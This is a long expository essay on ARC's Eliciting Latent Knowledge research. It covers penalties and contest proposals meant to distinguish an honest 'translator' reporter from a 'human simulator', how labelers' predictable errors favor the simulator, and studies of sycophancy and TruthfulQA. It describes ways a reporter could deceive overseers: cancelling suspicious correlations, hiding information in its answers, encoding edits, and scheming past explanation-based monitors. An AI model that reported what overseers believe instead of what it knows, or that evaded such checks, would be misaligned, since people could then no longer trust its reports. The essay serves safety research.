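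The logarithm is the number of extra bits that someone who has the reporter needs to identify the right predictor. That number is three for a reporter that works with eight equally likely predictors and 500 for one that works with 2⁵⁰⁰. So some of the translator's extra length also helps describe the predictor, and the penalty is reduced to account for this.

A simulator can get the same credit by memorizing something about the intended predictor. Before answering, it quickly checks that the predictor is the expected one, and it gives nonsense answers if the check fails. This makes it work with only one predictor, which avoids the penalty. The memorized description can be short even if the predictor is enormous, as it might be for a simulation of vast numbers of atoms obeying a few laws. Such a predictor can also make translation longer and slower than simulation, so adding the earlier penalties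 doesn't help.

Christiano and colleagues point out a possible flaw in their own counterexample. A good predictor must also represent the room's starting condition, including the people in it, and human psychology has no short description. They doubt this saves the proposal, because a simulator describes the human part of the predictor as well as a translator does, but they don't consider the matter completely settled.

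### Penalizing inconsistency

The remaining penalty compares answers across scenes. If a reporter mentions tampering in a scene where it is obvious, but not in a nearly identical scene where it is slightly better hidden, a person might suspect that it reports only what viewers can see. Some inconsistencies are statistical. Christiano and colleagues return to the example in which the robber fails to take the diamond 1% of the time and the vault tampers with its sensors 1% of the time. They add a feature of some plans that looks harmless, such as repeatedly reading one location in memory, but helps corrupt the camera. Among plans with this feature, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the vault stopping the robber, so the diamond appears safe about half the time. A person who doesn't understand the feature still thinks each event has a 1% chance.

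The simulator takes the forecast that the diamond will appear safe half the time and interprets it as a person would. The person considers tampering and a successful defense equally good explanations, so the simulator assigns each a 25% chance. It assigns only about 0.5% to both happening together, because either one explains the footage by itself. Unrelated events with these probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. The translator assigns 49% to tampering, 1% to a successful defense and about 0.5% to both, as expected of unrelated events. Penalizing the simulator's odd negative correlation would therefore favor the translator.

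Checks of this kind could be hard to pass with made-up answers, because the reporter answers about one scene without information about which other scenes the checker will compare with it. Detectives rely on something similar when they question two suspects in separate rooms. The counterexample is a reporter that looks for correlations likely to arouse suspicion and shifts its answers to cancel them. Shifting them in the right direction requires information about where people's expectations about the footage are wrong, and extracting this from the predictor would take a lot of computation. The reporter might instead use an intermediate model that needs less computation, perhaps only twice the size of the human's model when the predictor is a trillion times the size. Christiano and colleagues call their argument far from watertight, and I don't think it shows that such a model would usually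 be available.

All five counterexamples describe a predictor that is far larger than a person's model of the world, or at least takes a great deal of compute to run. With smaller predictors, several of the penalties might favor translation over a simulator built from scratch. Christiano and colleagues suggest, as a caricature, that a method that fails on a tidy predictor above a billion parameters might keep working on a messy real system up to a trillion, because most of the real system's parameters don't belong to one unified model. This is less reassuring if the predictor already contains a model of people that the reporter can reuse. A complexity penalty on the reporter alone doesn't count that model, so the simulator can be the simpler reporter even when the predictor is small.

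### What contestants proposed

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest in January and February 2022 that drew many more attempts to separate the two reporters. ARC awarded prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Most submissions explored approaches ARC had already considered.

One group of entries started from ARC's pair of scenes with identical footage, about which a simulator must give the same answers. Contestants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more or respond more to changes in the predictor's state. But a simulator can earn this reward by varying its answers at random. Suppose the footage doesn't show whether a guard was in the corridor, and a viewer would think both possibilities equally likely. The reporter takes some arbitrary digits from the predictor's state, uses them as a random seed to pick a possible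 world consistent with the footage, and describes that world. Its answers now change whenever the predictor's state changes, but the changes have nothing to do with the guard. On easy training scenes, every world it might pick gives the correct answer, so picking at random doesn't make it less accurate there. Picking a world this way also adds little to the simulator's length or running time, so if the original simulator was much shorter or faster than a translator, the new one is still shorter or faster.

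The largest group of prizewinners tried to exclude random variation by requiring the answers to be *useful*. They would train a second AI on some task, most often guessing the predictor's internal activations, and reward the reporter when its answers helped. A reporter can cheat by hiding information in its choice of words, so contestants allowed only a few possible answers and checked that the answers were consistent with one another. The reporter could then hide information in its answers about matters that the footage leaves open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Developers can leave out irrelevant questions like that one, but the footage may also leave open whether someone tampered with a camera. ARC considered it a substantial extra assumption that a reporter could hide information this way efficiently, and gave prizes to proposals that failed only in this way.

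Other contestants tried to recognize a simulator by how easily it could be adapted to other tasks. Since it contains a model of people, a small modification might turn it into a good predictor of human behavior, and developers could penalize reporters that are easy to modify in this way. ARC replied that a program can be scrambled so that it gives the same answers but is very hard to adapt to anything else. Scrambling would make the simulator longer, though perhaps not as long as a translator. ARC's reply shows that the test can fail, but it gives no reason to expect training to find a scrambled program unless the penalty pushes training toward one.

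Sam Marks proposed penalizing sudden changes in a model's answers, because a viewer's opinion can change suddenly when the world changes only a little. For example, a robber might raise a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, and the footage shows nothing wrong. A translator describes the ninth and tenth attempts in nearly the same way, but a simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty would catch this if similar scenes always produced similar states in the predictor, but ARC pointed out that they may not. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting "not" changes the state slightly and the meaning completely, so the translator's answers would also change suddenly.

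Several entries limited what the reporter could read. If the reporter chooses which parts of the predictor's state to use, it can again choose those that settle the viewer's opinion first. If developers fix the parts in advance, the translator may fail, because a predictor that keeps a running list of claims might store the diamond's location in a different place each time. Two other entries would compress the predictor's state to try to keep the facts while discarding the details of the footage. In principle, the best compression describes only the differences that matter to people and also copies people's mistakes. ARC was unsure whether a real system could compute such a compression, and said the approach seemed to make a bad reporter's job harder.

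Abram Demski proposed using the reporter to edit the predictor. Developers would make the smallest change to the predictor's state that turns the answer "the diamond is there" into "the diamond is gone", then rerun the later computation and check whether the other answers were still consistent. If the reporter is a translator, the edit should change how the state represents the diamond itself. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that checks one small, fixed part of the state. While that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a labeler. When someone changes it, the reporter treats the change as a code and answers as a person would if they supposed the diamond was gone. Changing that part is then the smallest edit that produces the new answer, and all the answers are consistent.

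Another family of proposals resembles a common hope in machine learning, that a model trained to be honest while it is weak will stay honest as it improves. Developers would train a series of gradually stronger predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalize only the difference between one reporter and the next. The first predictor is so simple that translation is the easiest way to answer. At each later step, updating the translator should require a smaller change than replacing it with a simulator. This fails if the predictor acquires an entirely new representation of the world. In the Game of Life, for instance, a predictor that has modeled moving objects might start to model individual cells as well, at first giving the new method only a little weight. The reporter must then learn to translate the new representation all at once, and simulating a labeler for that part may be a smaller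 change. The result could be a reporter that translates some of what the predictor represents and simulates a labeler for the rest, depending on how the predictor stores each fact.

Some contestants suggested training many reporters and trusting those that agree. If most of them are simulators, this selects a simulator. For anyone who had to deal with a powerful model at short notice, Christiano and colleagues had recommended training a varied collection of reporters, with different penalties and data, and treating a plan as dangerous if even one reporter described tampering. A single warning is informative because a simulator would not be expected to report tampering that a viewer wouldn't see. This method would stop working if training rewarded alarming answers whether or not they were true.

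The counterexamples to the contest entries often start from the assumption that simulation is much simpler and faster than translation. If so, a modified simulator can usually meet an additional requirement and still be simpler and faster than a translator.

### How ARC's work changed

In December 2021, ARC was fairly optimistic. Christiano and colleagues had at first thought the core difficulty was finding any loss that favored the translator. By the time they published, several of their techniques seemed able to handle the simplest version of the problem, and they were no longer sure a fundamental obstacle existed. Christiano gave a 25% chance of progress within a year large enough to change the overall picture. The group was also unsure how much such progress would achieve, because matching the AI's concepts to human ones might be half of the remaining difficulty or only a twentieth, depending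 on how hard it was to deal with models that carry out their own optimization.

ARC has since stopped pursuing most of the approaches in that report. The approach closest to its current work was the one that most excited its researchers at the time, though it was also one of the vaguest. It involved examining *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. A translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's own variables are, while a simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that a person would accept. If developers could trace the reason, they might tell the two apart even when their answers were identical, but nobody could say precisely what a "reason" was.

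The later work tries to explain what a network computes, with a more concrete test of success. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Eric Neyman described a new focus on understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling does. Sampling means running the network on many random inputs and counting what happens. It works badly for rare behavior: if a network misbehaves on one input in a billion, a million random samples will almost certainly miss it. An explanation of the network's mechanism might reveal the misbehavior without finding such an input. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, the goal is to predict properties of a network's outputs by reasoning, with guaranteed accuracy at least as good as sampling's.

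By May 2026, the Alignment Research Center had announced a public contest to improve its methods of estimation for small networks with random weights. These networks have no knowledge to report, so this is basic research that may or may not lead to a way of choosing between reporters. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said he was back as executive director and would spend the next six months mainly on finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect and correct misalignment, which he called "an ambitious bet".

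*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by David Matolcsi, raises a new form of the problem of choosing what to prefer. The objection concerns scheming, where a model behaves well in training while pursuing a hidden goal. An explanation has limited room, so it would have to leave out countless details that don't affect the model's performance, yet still cover the scheming, which doesn't improve performance or make the explanation simpler either. A commenter on the critique who had returned to ARC later claimed much clearer answers to most of its questions in 2026 than in 2025.

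### What ordinary training favors

Most of these arguments are about a hypothetical learner that favors short programs, fast programs or a mixture of the two. Ordinary neural network training clearly favors some functions over others. A large network can memorize random labels, yet the same kind of network usually does well on new examples when trained on real labels. Researchers often call this a preference for simplicity, but program length is at best a rough guide to it. Gradient descent starts from particular weights and changes them in small steps, so a function with a short program may be hard to reach, while one with a long program may need only minor changes to what the network already does.

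In 2021, Christiano approximated training as fitting the data with a penalty on the squared distance from the starting weights. When a reader questioned the comparison of bits, he replied that he wasn't committed to a simplicity preference as the right assumption. Christiano and colleagues use the sum of the squared weights as their example of a complexity penalty, but say it is probably not the most realistic choice.

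There is less reason to expect training to favor speed. A standard network runs every input through the same number of layers, so an answer it could have computed in three layers takes as much computation as one that needs thirty. Unless developers add a penalty on time, the loss doesn't reward finishing early. But a reporter with only a few layers of its own can't carry out a long chain of inference, so it has to rely on whatever the predictor has nearly finished computing.

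If distance from the starting weights matters and the reporter can do little computation, then which strategy training selects depends mainly on which answer is easier to reach from what the model has already learned. For the position of a large object in a physics simulation, this could well be the truth, since the predictor needs the position anyway and may never have modeled a viewer. For a language model trained on human writing, it could be what a person would say, particularly on subjects where people often repeat the same mistake. Christiano and colleagues also warn against sharing parameters between the predictor and the reporter just so the reporter can learn from fewer examples, because the shared parameters may be what makes imitating people easy.

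## How labelers' predictable errors are learned

Inductive bias alone determines whether training produces the direct translator or the human simulator only if the labels contain no mistakes. Real labelers make mistakes, and Christiano and colleagues point out that the simulator can reach a lower loss than the translator by copying systematic ones, which a model can predict from the question or the scene. Random mistakes give the simulator no such advantage, so developers need to know what kind of mistakes their labelers make as well as how many.

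### Random slips and regular mistakes

Suppose labelers answer yes-or-no questions about the vault and press the wrong key one time in ten, whatever the scene. If the diamond is gone, the label for "Is the diamond in the vault?" will be "no" with 90% probability. Under the logarithmic loss, the best reporter gives "no" a probability of 90%, and it will answer "no" if it must pick one answer. It can therefore be more accurate than the labelers it learned from. The same holds for any rate of slips η below one half, because the true answer is still the most probable label, with probability 1 − η. The slips raise the loss of the translator and the simulator equally, because neither can predict them.

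Now suppose the labelers never press the wrong key but always answer "yes", falsely, when a thief has put a screen in front of the camera. The best-fitting answer in these scenes is then "yes", and more labels would only make a model more certain of it. A majority vote among five labelers would not help, because all five make the same mistake. If screens appear in 1% of the training scenes, 99% of the labels are correct, compared with 90% in the first case, but the reporter that best fits these labels is wrong in every scene with a screen.

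An overall error rate can therefore mislead, because the best-fitting answer depends on the error rate within each group of scenes that the model can tell apart from the rest. Suppose there are two possible answers. If labelers are wrong about 30% of the scenes in a group, the truth is still the more probable label there, although a reporter can lower its loss by being less confident. If they are wrong about 70%, the falsehood is more probable. With more than two possible answers, the truth can still be the most probable label even when most labels are wrong, provided the wrong labels are spread across several answers.

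### Why the best classifier passes through the labeler

Whether a mistake counts as random depends on what the model can observe. In the strawberry example from *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, User2 slips on a banana peel and accidentally marks a scarf as a strawberry. Nothing about the scarf explains this label, but a system with information about the control room can learn that positive labels are more likely when there is a banana peel on the floor. Convincing fakes can also cause predictable errors. If some plastic strawberries get into the training set and User2 marks them as real, the system can predict those labels by modeling what makes people think they see a strawberry, but not from any fact about strawberry farms.

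Yudkowsky's general argument relies on the order of causes, which runs from the strawberry through User2's judgment to the button press. A model of User2's judgment accounts for real strawberries, because they affect that judgment, and also for User2's misperceptions. A concept that covers only strawberries misses those misperceptions because they happen later in the chain. The model of User2's judgment therefore predicts the labels at least as well, and better whenever User2 makes predictable errors. This is the reasoning behind the remark that the best possible classifier "will always pass through User2".

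Yudkowsky's claim concerns the limit of advanced intelligence. A system that has no useful model of User2 cannot exploit User2's errors, so it may learn the concept of a strawberry and pass every test. The problem would then appear only when the system, or a more capable successor, came to understand User2's psychology. Yudkowsky thought designers might be able to stop a learning algorithm from including the labeler in its concept of a strawberry, but he expected it to learn the better classifier in another form. For example, the system might classify objects by very complicated physical properties that together amount to "looks like a strawberry to User2".

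Christiano and colleagues note that "best possible" could mean, for example, the best fit to the existing training data, the simplest way of predicting that data, or the best fit to a larger dataset of the same kind. They consider labeling errors a less fundamental obstacle than inductive bias. A training method that favored the translator when the data was perfect would still favor it if the data contained few enough errors. They don't think anyone can say in advance how many errors would be too many.

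### How many errors outweigh a head start

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. In Christiano's invented example of bit costs, the simulator's description was 9,000 bits shorter than the translator's. Suppose instead that the translator has a head start of that size. Suppose also that every question has two possible answers, that the simulator can predict every labeling error, and that training works like a trade-off between the length of a reporter and its fit to the data. It then selects the reporter with the lowest total of

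bits to describe the reporter + bits to record the labels, given the reporter's answers

The second term is the logarithmic loss, with logarithms in base 2. Let ε be the proportion of labels that are wrong. The translator cannot tell which ones they are, so the best it can do is give its own answer a probability of 1 − ε every time. Its average cost per label is then the binary entropy of ε:

H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

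The simulator predicts every label with certainty, so encoding the labels takes it zero bits per label. With N labels, the simulator is favored when N × H(ε) is greater than 9,000. For a million labels, H(ε) must exceed 0.009, which happens when ε is above about 0.076%, or roughly 760 errors.

| Number of labels | Error rate above which the simulator wins | Wrong labels at that rate |
|---|---|---|
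| 10,000 | about 32% | about 3,160 |
| 100,000 | about 1.1% | about 1,140 |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.076% | about 760 |
| 10,000,000 | about 0.006% | about 580 |

Most of the translator's loss comes from the wrong labels. Each wrong label adds log₂(1/ε) bits, which is about 10 bits at the threshold for a million labels. Rarer errors add more bits each, so fewer errors are needed to cancel the translator's head start in a larger dataset. At a constant error rate, more data hurts the translator, because its loss grows with every label while its head start stays the same. With 1% of labels wrong, the translator is favored on 100,000 labels but not on a million. With fewer than 9,000 labels it is always favored, since a yes-or-no label adds at most one bit on average to a calibrated reporter's loss.

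Christiano and colleagues give a much more cautious rule of thumb. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, they say, developers can clearly tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. A dataset of 10,000 examples that meets this standard will probably contain no errors. The table allows thousands of errors in a dataset of that size only because it assumes a strong bias toward translation, which nobody has measured.

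The simulator can also win when it predicts errors imperfectly. Suppose a million labels include 2,000 errors, all in a recognizable group of 4,000 scenes that labelers get wrong half the time. The translator needs about 20,800 bits to encode the labels. The simulator needs only 4,000, because it predicts at chance on the 4,000 difficult scenes and with certainty on the rest. It saves about 16,800 bits, more than enough to overcome the head start. If the same 2,000 errors were spread randomly over the whole dataset, the simulator would save nothing.

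A reporter can also exploit predictable errors without fully simulating the labeler. If all the errors have one simple cause, such as a camera angle that makes an empty pedestal look occupied, a translator could include an exception for that angle. Suppose the exception takes 200 bits to describe. In a dataset of a million labels, about a dozen such errors would be enough to make it worth including. The reporter would then repeat the labelers' mistake about this camera angle and otherwise tell the truth. A complete model of the labeler becomes the shorter option when the errors are so varied that describing them individually would take more bits.

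Real training doesn't work by counting bits. It might stop before fitting a few hundred rare errors, and would then tolerate more of them than the table suggests. If the predictor already contains a good model of people, the translator may start with no advantage, and even a few predictable errors would then count against it.

### Mistakes and habits that people share

Labelers often get a question wrong for the same reasons. The 2019 essay *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* mentions biases in quick judgments, lack of expertise, and questions that require more computation than a person can do. For example, it can take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law to decide whether medical malpractice caused an injury. People who have neither might judge by how serious the injury looks, and a model could learn to predict their judgments. The essay also warns that a system trained on human data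 might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people say are best.

Early experiments found that models can learn the habits of the particular people who write their training data. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, trained BERT, a strong language model at the time, on three datasets written by paid workers. Adding a code to each example that identified its author raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, which asks questions based on scientific facts, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, but that gain could easily have been due to chance.

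BERT could often identify prolific authors from their writing. One worker had written 24% of OpenBookQA, and the model recognized this person's examples with an F1 score of 0.8, where 1 would mean no missed examples and no false alarms. It did much worse on MNLI, which had 380 authors and over 400,000 examples. Geva and colleagues then tested models on examples by authors whose work was not in the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy on examples from five groups of less prolific authors was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size.

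Geva and colleagues tested whether these authors just wrote harder questions by moving between 10% and 30% of a prolific author's examples from the test set into the training set. Accuracy on the author's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which would be surprising if the questions were just hard. However, the workers wrote both the questions and the answers, so the models may have learned habits of phrasing that went with correct labels. The experiments are evidence that models learn to use information about who produced the data when it lowers the training loss, but they don't show models learning false answers.

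*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. It tests for "imitative falsehoods", which are false statements that are probable continuations of a model's training text. The people who wrote that text played a role similar to that of labelers, because training rewarded the model for predicting their words.

Lin and colleagues found that larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family, as one would expect if larger models were better at predicting what people write. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered, "You smash a mirror," while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The best model in the study answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. To check whether the phrasing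 of the questions caused the larger models' errors, Lin and colleagues also tried questions with the same syntax that did not involve misconceptions, and the larger models did better than the smaller ones on these.

The 58% figure is a poor guide to performance on everyday questions, because Lin and colleagues had discarded many candidate questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. The tendency of larger models to score lower was stronger evidence of imitation, but it has since ended. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) reported that the most capable models now tended to get the highest scores, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on a new version with two answer choices. They attributed the change partly to post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which can target truthfulness.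 Scores also seemed to improve with size in recent models without post-training, although they were unsure whether this held for free-form answers. So a model trained on human text doesn't necessarily repeat more misconceptions as it gets better at predicting that text. The text also includes people correcting misconceptions, and the model's answers may depend on whether it is predicting those people or the ones who repeat the misconceptions.

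High scores on TruthfulQA are also weaker evidence of truthfulness than they seem. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) reported that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Evans and colleagues responded with the two-choice version, but they doubted that models had been exploiting the flaw much, because nearly all the models scored higher on the new version.

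The new version has its own flaw. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple statistical classifier to six surface features of each answer, such as its length, how much it hedges and how many negations it contains. Without access to the questions, the classifier identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Negation was the strongest clue. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is partly to be expected, because "no" is often the right reply to a question based on a misconception.

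Namjoo and colleagues also tested whether trained models learn these clues. They trained classifiers on TruthfulQA and tested them on 131 new questions where the false answer had the features that usually go with true ones. One based on Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, was right only 26.7% of the time, far worse than guessing. When they trained it on a subset of TruthfulQA chosen to remove most of the surface clues, its accuracy rose to 45.0%. The classifier could make these errors even if the original labels were all correct, because a regular feature of how people had written the true answers was enough to teach it something other than truth.

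### Raters who prefer agreement

Much of the training that turns language models into assistants uses preferences instead of written answers. A rater compares two responses and picks the better one, a preference model learns to predict these choices, and the assistant learns to produce responses that the preference model scores highly. If raters often prefer responses that agree with them, even when the raters are wrong, training will reward agreement. Researchers call the resulting behavior sycophancy.

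Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic collected from paid raters. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or assertive, and fitted a statistical model that predicted the rater's choice from these features. The model predicted new choices with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Being more truthful also made a response more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points.

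The raters' choices therefore gave a mixed signal, and training on it had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues selected responses more strongly by the scores of the preference model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. In one test of five assistants of the time, they confirmed that each could say who wrote 15 famous poems, then asked it to analyze the poems while attributing them to the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the mistake without correcting it. Like the human simulator, they had the right answer available but gave answers that matched a person's belief. Here, though, that person was the user, who may have had quite different views from the people who rated the training data.

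Later work has found that raters' preference for agreement is often weak and isn't always a mistake, since preferring a response that confirms a correct claim is a good choice. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, accounted for this by having a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. They studied HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from the public, and Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries. They measured the preference for agreement as a margin, which is the percentage of comparisons where the preferred response was the more agreeable one minus the percentage where it was the less agreeable one.

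| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Overall margin | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Margin for valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Margin for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

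Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favored agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims, while the Community Alignment raters slightly favored disagreement. When a claim had more serious consequences, the margin rose from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF. These results count against the idea that people generally reward flattery, and they suggest that a model could predict choices better if it could infer what kind of person was judging and what instructions that person had. A language model judged whether the claims were valid, which makes the finer comparisons less certain, although its judgments matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 test items.

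In other research from 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that Cheng and colleagues examined four datasets and found slightly more sycophancy in preferred responses than in rejected ones. Even raters' correct choices could contribute to sycophancy. If most of the claims in a dataset are valid, raters will usually be right to reward agreement, and a model may learn to agree even when a claim is invalid.

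A biased automated labeler can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model as a judge and searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make it favor sycophantic responses. They wrote pairs of grading instructions, one emphasizing a value and the other suppressing it, and trained a small model on the judge's scores. After 1,000 training steps, emphasizing these values had produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. With randomly chosen values, some effects went in the opposite direction. The experiment used only one small model and values chosen to encourage sycophancy, but it changed the labeler while keeping the rest of the training setup the same, which studies of existing datasets cannot do.

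### Error rates in answer keys

Even careful experts produce answer keys with far more errors than the calculation for a million labels allows. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of whether models' written reasoning reflects what influenced their answers, cites an error rate of about 6.7% for MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. For TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues asked an outside researcher to choose between a true and a false answer to each of 100 questions, and the researcher disagreed with the answer key on 7%. A second person answered 250 questions, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of those answers as false. They suspected that the outsiders had made some of the mistakes, partly for lack of time, so the answer key's error rate may be lower.

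MMLU's error rate is almost 90 times the threshold of 0.076%, but the comparison has limits. Developers use these datasets mainly to test models, and TruthfulQA's 817 questions are too few to overcome a 9,000-bit head start, however many of the answers are wrong. MMLU also has four options per question instead of two. The rates still indicate how often experts make mistakes when they write answer keys, and a training set of a million yes-or-no labels with MMLU's error rate would contain 67,000 wrong ones.

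These errors need not be predictable, however. If someone copies the wrong letter into an answer key, the error is random, and a simulator can't learn to predict it. If several question writers relied on the same outdated textbook, a model could learn to predict the resulting errors. *Lie to Me* reports that MMLU's errors are concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics. This makes them partly predictable, since a model could learn to be less confident about the answer key in virology. But it couldn't predict from the subject alone which virology answers are wrong or which wrong option the key gives.

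The simulator would need only about 2,300 of the 67,000 errors, or roughly 3.4%, to be fully predictable to overcome the translator's head start. Each predictable error would save the simulator about four bits instead of ten or more, because with so many wrong labels the translator would already be less confident in its answers. Both reporters would need about the same number of bits for the remaining errors. The published error rates for MMLU and TruthfulQA don't separate predictable errors from random ones, so they don't show whether either answer key has enough predictable errors.

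## Training methods for labels known to be imperfect

Predictable labeling mistakes matter most for a model that fits its training data as well as possible. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an evaluator that scores each answer against its own best guess. They call a model robustly capable if it gets the highest achievable score under every change in its environment. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and a model can learn how those mistakes arise, then every robustly capable model reports what the evaluator believes.

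The theorem's conclusion may not hold in practice, because no real model gets the highest achievable score everywhere. If training has a bias toward the direct translator, the model might never learn to reproduce a handful of label errors. Developers can try to make errors that rare, or stop treating labels as answers to reproduce.

### A more forgiving loss

Christiano and colleagues suggest a loss that depends little on how labelers tend to word their answers. To score an answer, the training process generates an alternative answer to the same question. The first answer gets a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than the alternative, and 0 otherwise.

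Suppose that in 10,000 scenes a direct translator would differ from the labelers 1,500 times in wording, 300 times on doubtful matters, and 20 times where the labelers are confident but wrong. Training it to reproduce the labels would penalize all 1,820 differences, while the forgiving loss would penalize at most 20. But those 20 include scenes like the one with the thief's screen, where the translator answers that the diamond is gone, the alternative answer is that it is there, and a confident labeler rates the translator's answer as clearly worse.

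The forgiving loss also handles probabilities poorly. If the diamond stays in the vault, a forecast that gave this a 10% chance isn't unambiguously worse than one that gave it 90%, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Christiano and colleagues propose that the predictor draw one complete possible situation at a time and the reporter describe it. If the reporter reports that the diamond is present in 900 of 1,000 draws, the estimated probability that it is present is 90%.

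### Caveats, outliers and error margins

To catch labelers' confident mistakes, Christiano and colleagues would train an AI critic to point out how a judgment might be wrong. If a thief has put a screen in front of the camera, the critic could mention that such a screen would produce the same footage. Even if the labeler doesn't believe this happened, they may become unsure and give no judgment, in which case the scene adds no false label.

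Christiano and colleagues expect this task to be fairly easy for a model that can predict events, people's judgments and the truth, since it must represent human reasoning well. A weaker model might miss some flaws, but those flaws are also less dangerous. Christiano gave the example of a labeler who counts the chairs in a room and overlooks one that is out of sight. If the model has no information about that chair, a human simulator gets no advantage from predicting the mistake.

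The method assumes that training gets the critic to reveal the flaws it can detect. If developers reward caveats that labelers find convincing, the critic may learn to raise only familiar doubts. For example, a warning about an exotic attack on the camera's transistors might not convince a confident labeler.

The larger the dataset, the rarer the remaining errors must be. For 10,000 examples, Christiano and colleagues' rule of thumb is an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. They say developers who want a billion labels without a single error need a rate of about 1 in a billion. Even that rate is a little too high, because if errors are independent, a billion labels would contain one error on average and have only a 37% chance of containing none. A 99% chance of none would require a rate of about 1 in 100 billion.

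Both margins depend on the assumption that training would choose the translator if the labels were perfect. The 10,000-example margin also requires a way of learning from few examples that doesn't favor the human simulator, so the method can't share parameters with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the hardest cases will need a lot of data anyway, because in those cases the translator is complicated relative to the predictor. They think an error rate of one in a billion may be achievable with realistic care, but fear that taking that much care over every label would cost too much.

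To find the labels that matter most, developers would set aside some scenes on which the translator and the simulator disagree, then look for training examples that strongly affect the reporter's answers there. One tool for this is influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if an example had less weight in training. Developers could then discard the influential examples or relabel them more carefully.

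Looking for individual labels that strongly influence the model works best when a few odd labels determine whether it learns to report the truth or to predict its labelers. If 2,000 labels all reflect the same misconception, removing any one of them changes very little, so none stands out. Developers would have to look for influential groups of labels instead, which is harder if they don't already suspect what the labelers are getting wrong.

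### Two labeling processes and two heads

Developers can add labels that correct some of the mistakes instead of removing doubtful labels. Christiano proposed this in 2021, using a simple labeling process and a more careful one. In the simple process, a person at the scene answers questions about it. In the careful one, labelers gather footage, other people's answers and computer records, then work out the best answer they can, possibly with AI assistance. Developers then build a small dataset of questions that the simple process gets right, and a larger one that also includes some questions it gets wrong, perhaps a tenth as many.

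A reporter that predicts the simple process fails on the added questions, but one that predicts the careful process gets them right. Christiano kept his invented description lengths of 1,000 bits for predicting the simple process and 10,000 for translating, and added a length of 2,000 for predicting the careful process. The added labels eliminate the shortest reporter, but a preference for short descriptions still favors the one that predicts the careful process, which is 8,000 bits shorter than the translator.

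To remove this disadvantage, Christiano designed a model with two answering heads, which are output parts that share one model of the world. The first head gives the model's answer. Ideally, it is a direct translator and the second head predicts the simple labeling process. Training first fills in both heads and about half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. It then fills in the rest on the condition that the two heads agree on the small dataset.

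This condition saves bits because it excludes most ways of completing the model. A translator head already specifies what words mean, and very few possible models of people would use words in the same way. Christiano assumed that the fraction was 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which saves 10,000 bits. If the whole world model takes N bits, the total is

(N/2 + 10,000 + 1,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

An ordinary simulator of the simple process also costs N + 1,000, so the translator has only drawn level. The larger dataset is meant to put it ahead, because the first head has to match that dataset too. This excludes every model whose first head predicts the simple process. The remaining combinations have these costs:

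| First head | Second head | Bits beyond N |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | Predicts simple process | 1,000 |
| Translator | Predicts careful process | 2,000 |
| Translator | Translator | 10,000 |
| Predicts careful process | Predicts careful process | 2,000 |
| Predicts careful process | Translator | 2,000 |
| Predicts careful process | Predicts simple process | At least 2,000, minus any saving from agreement |

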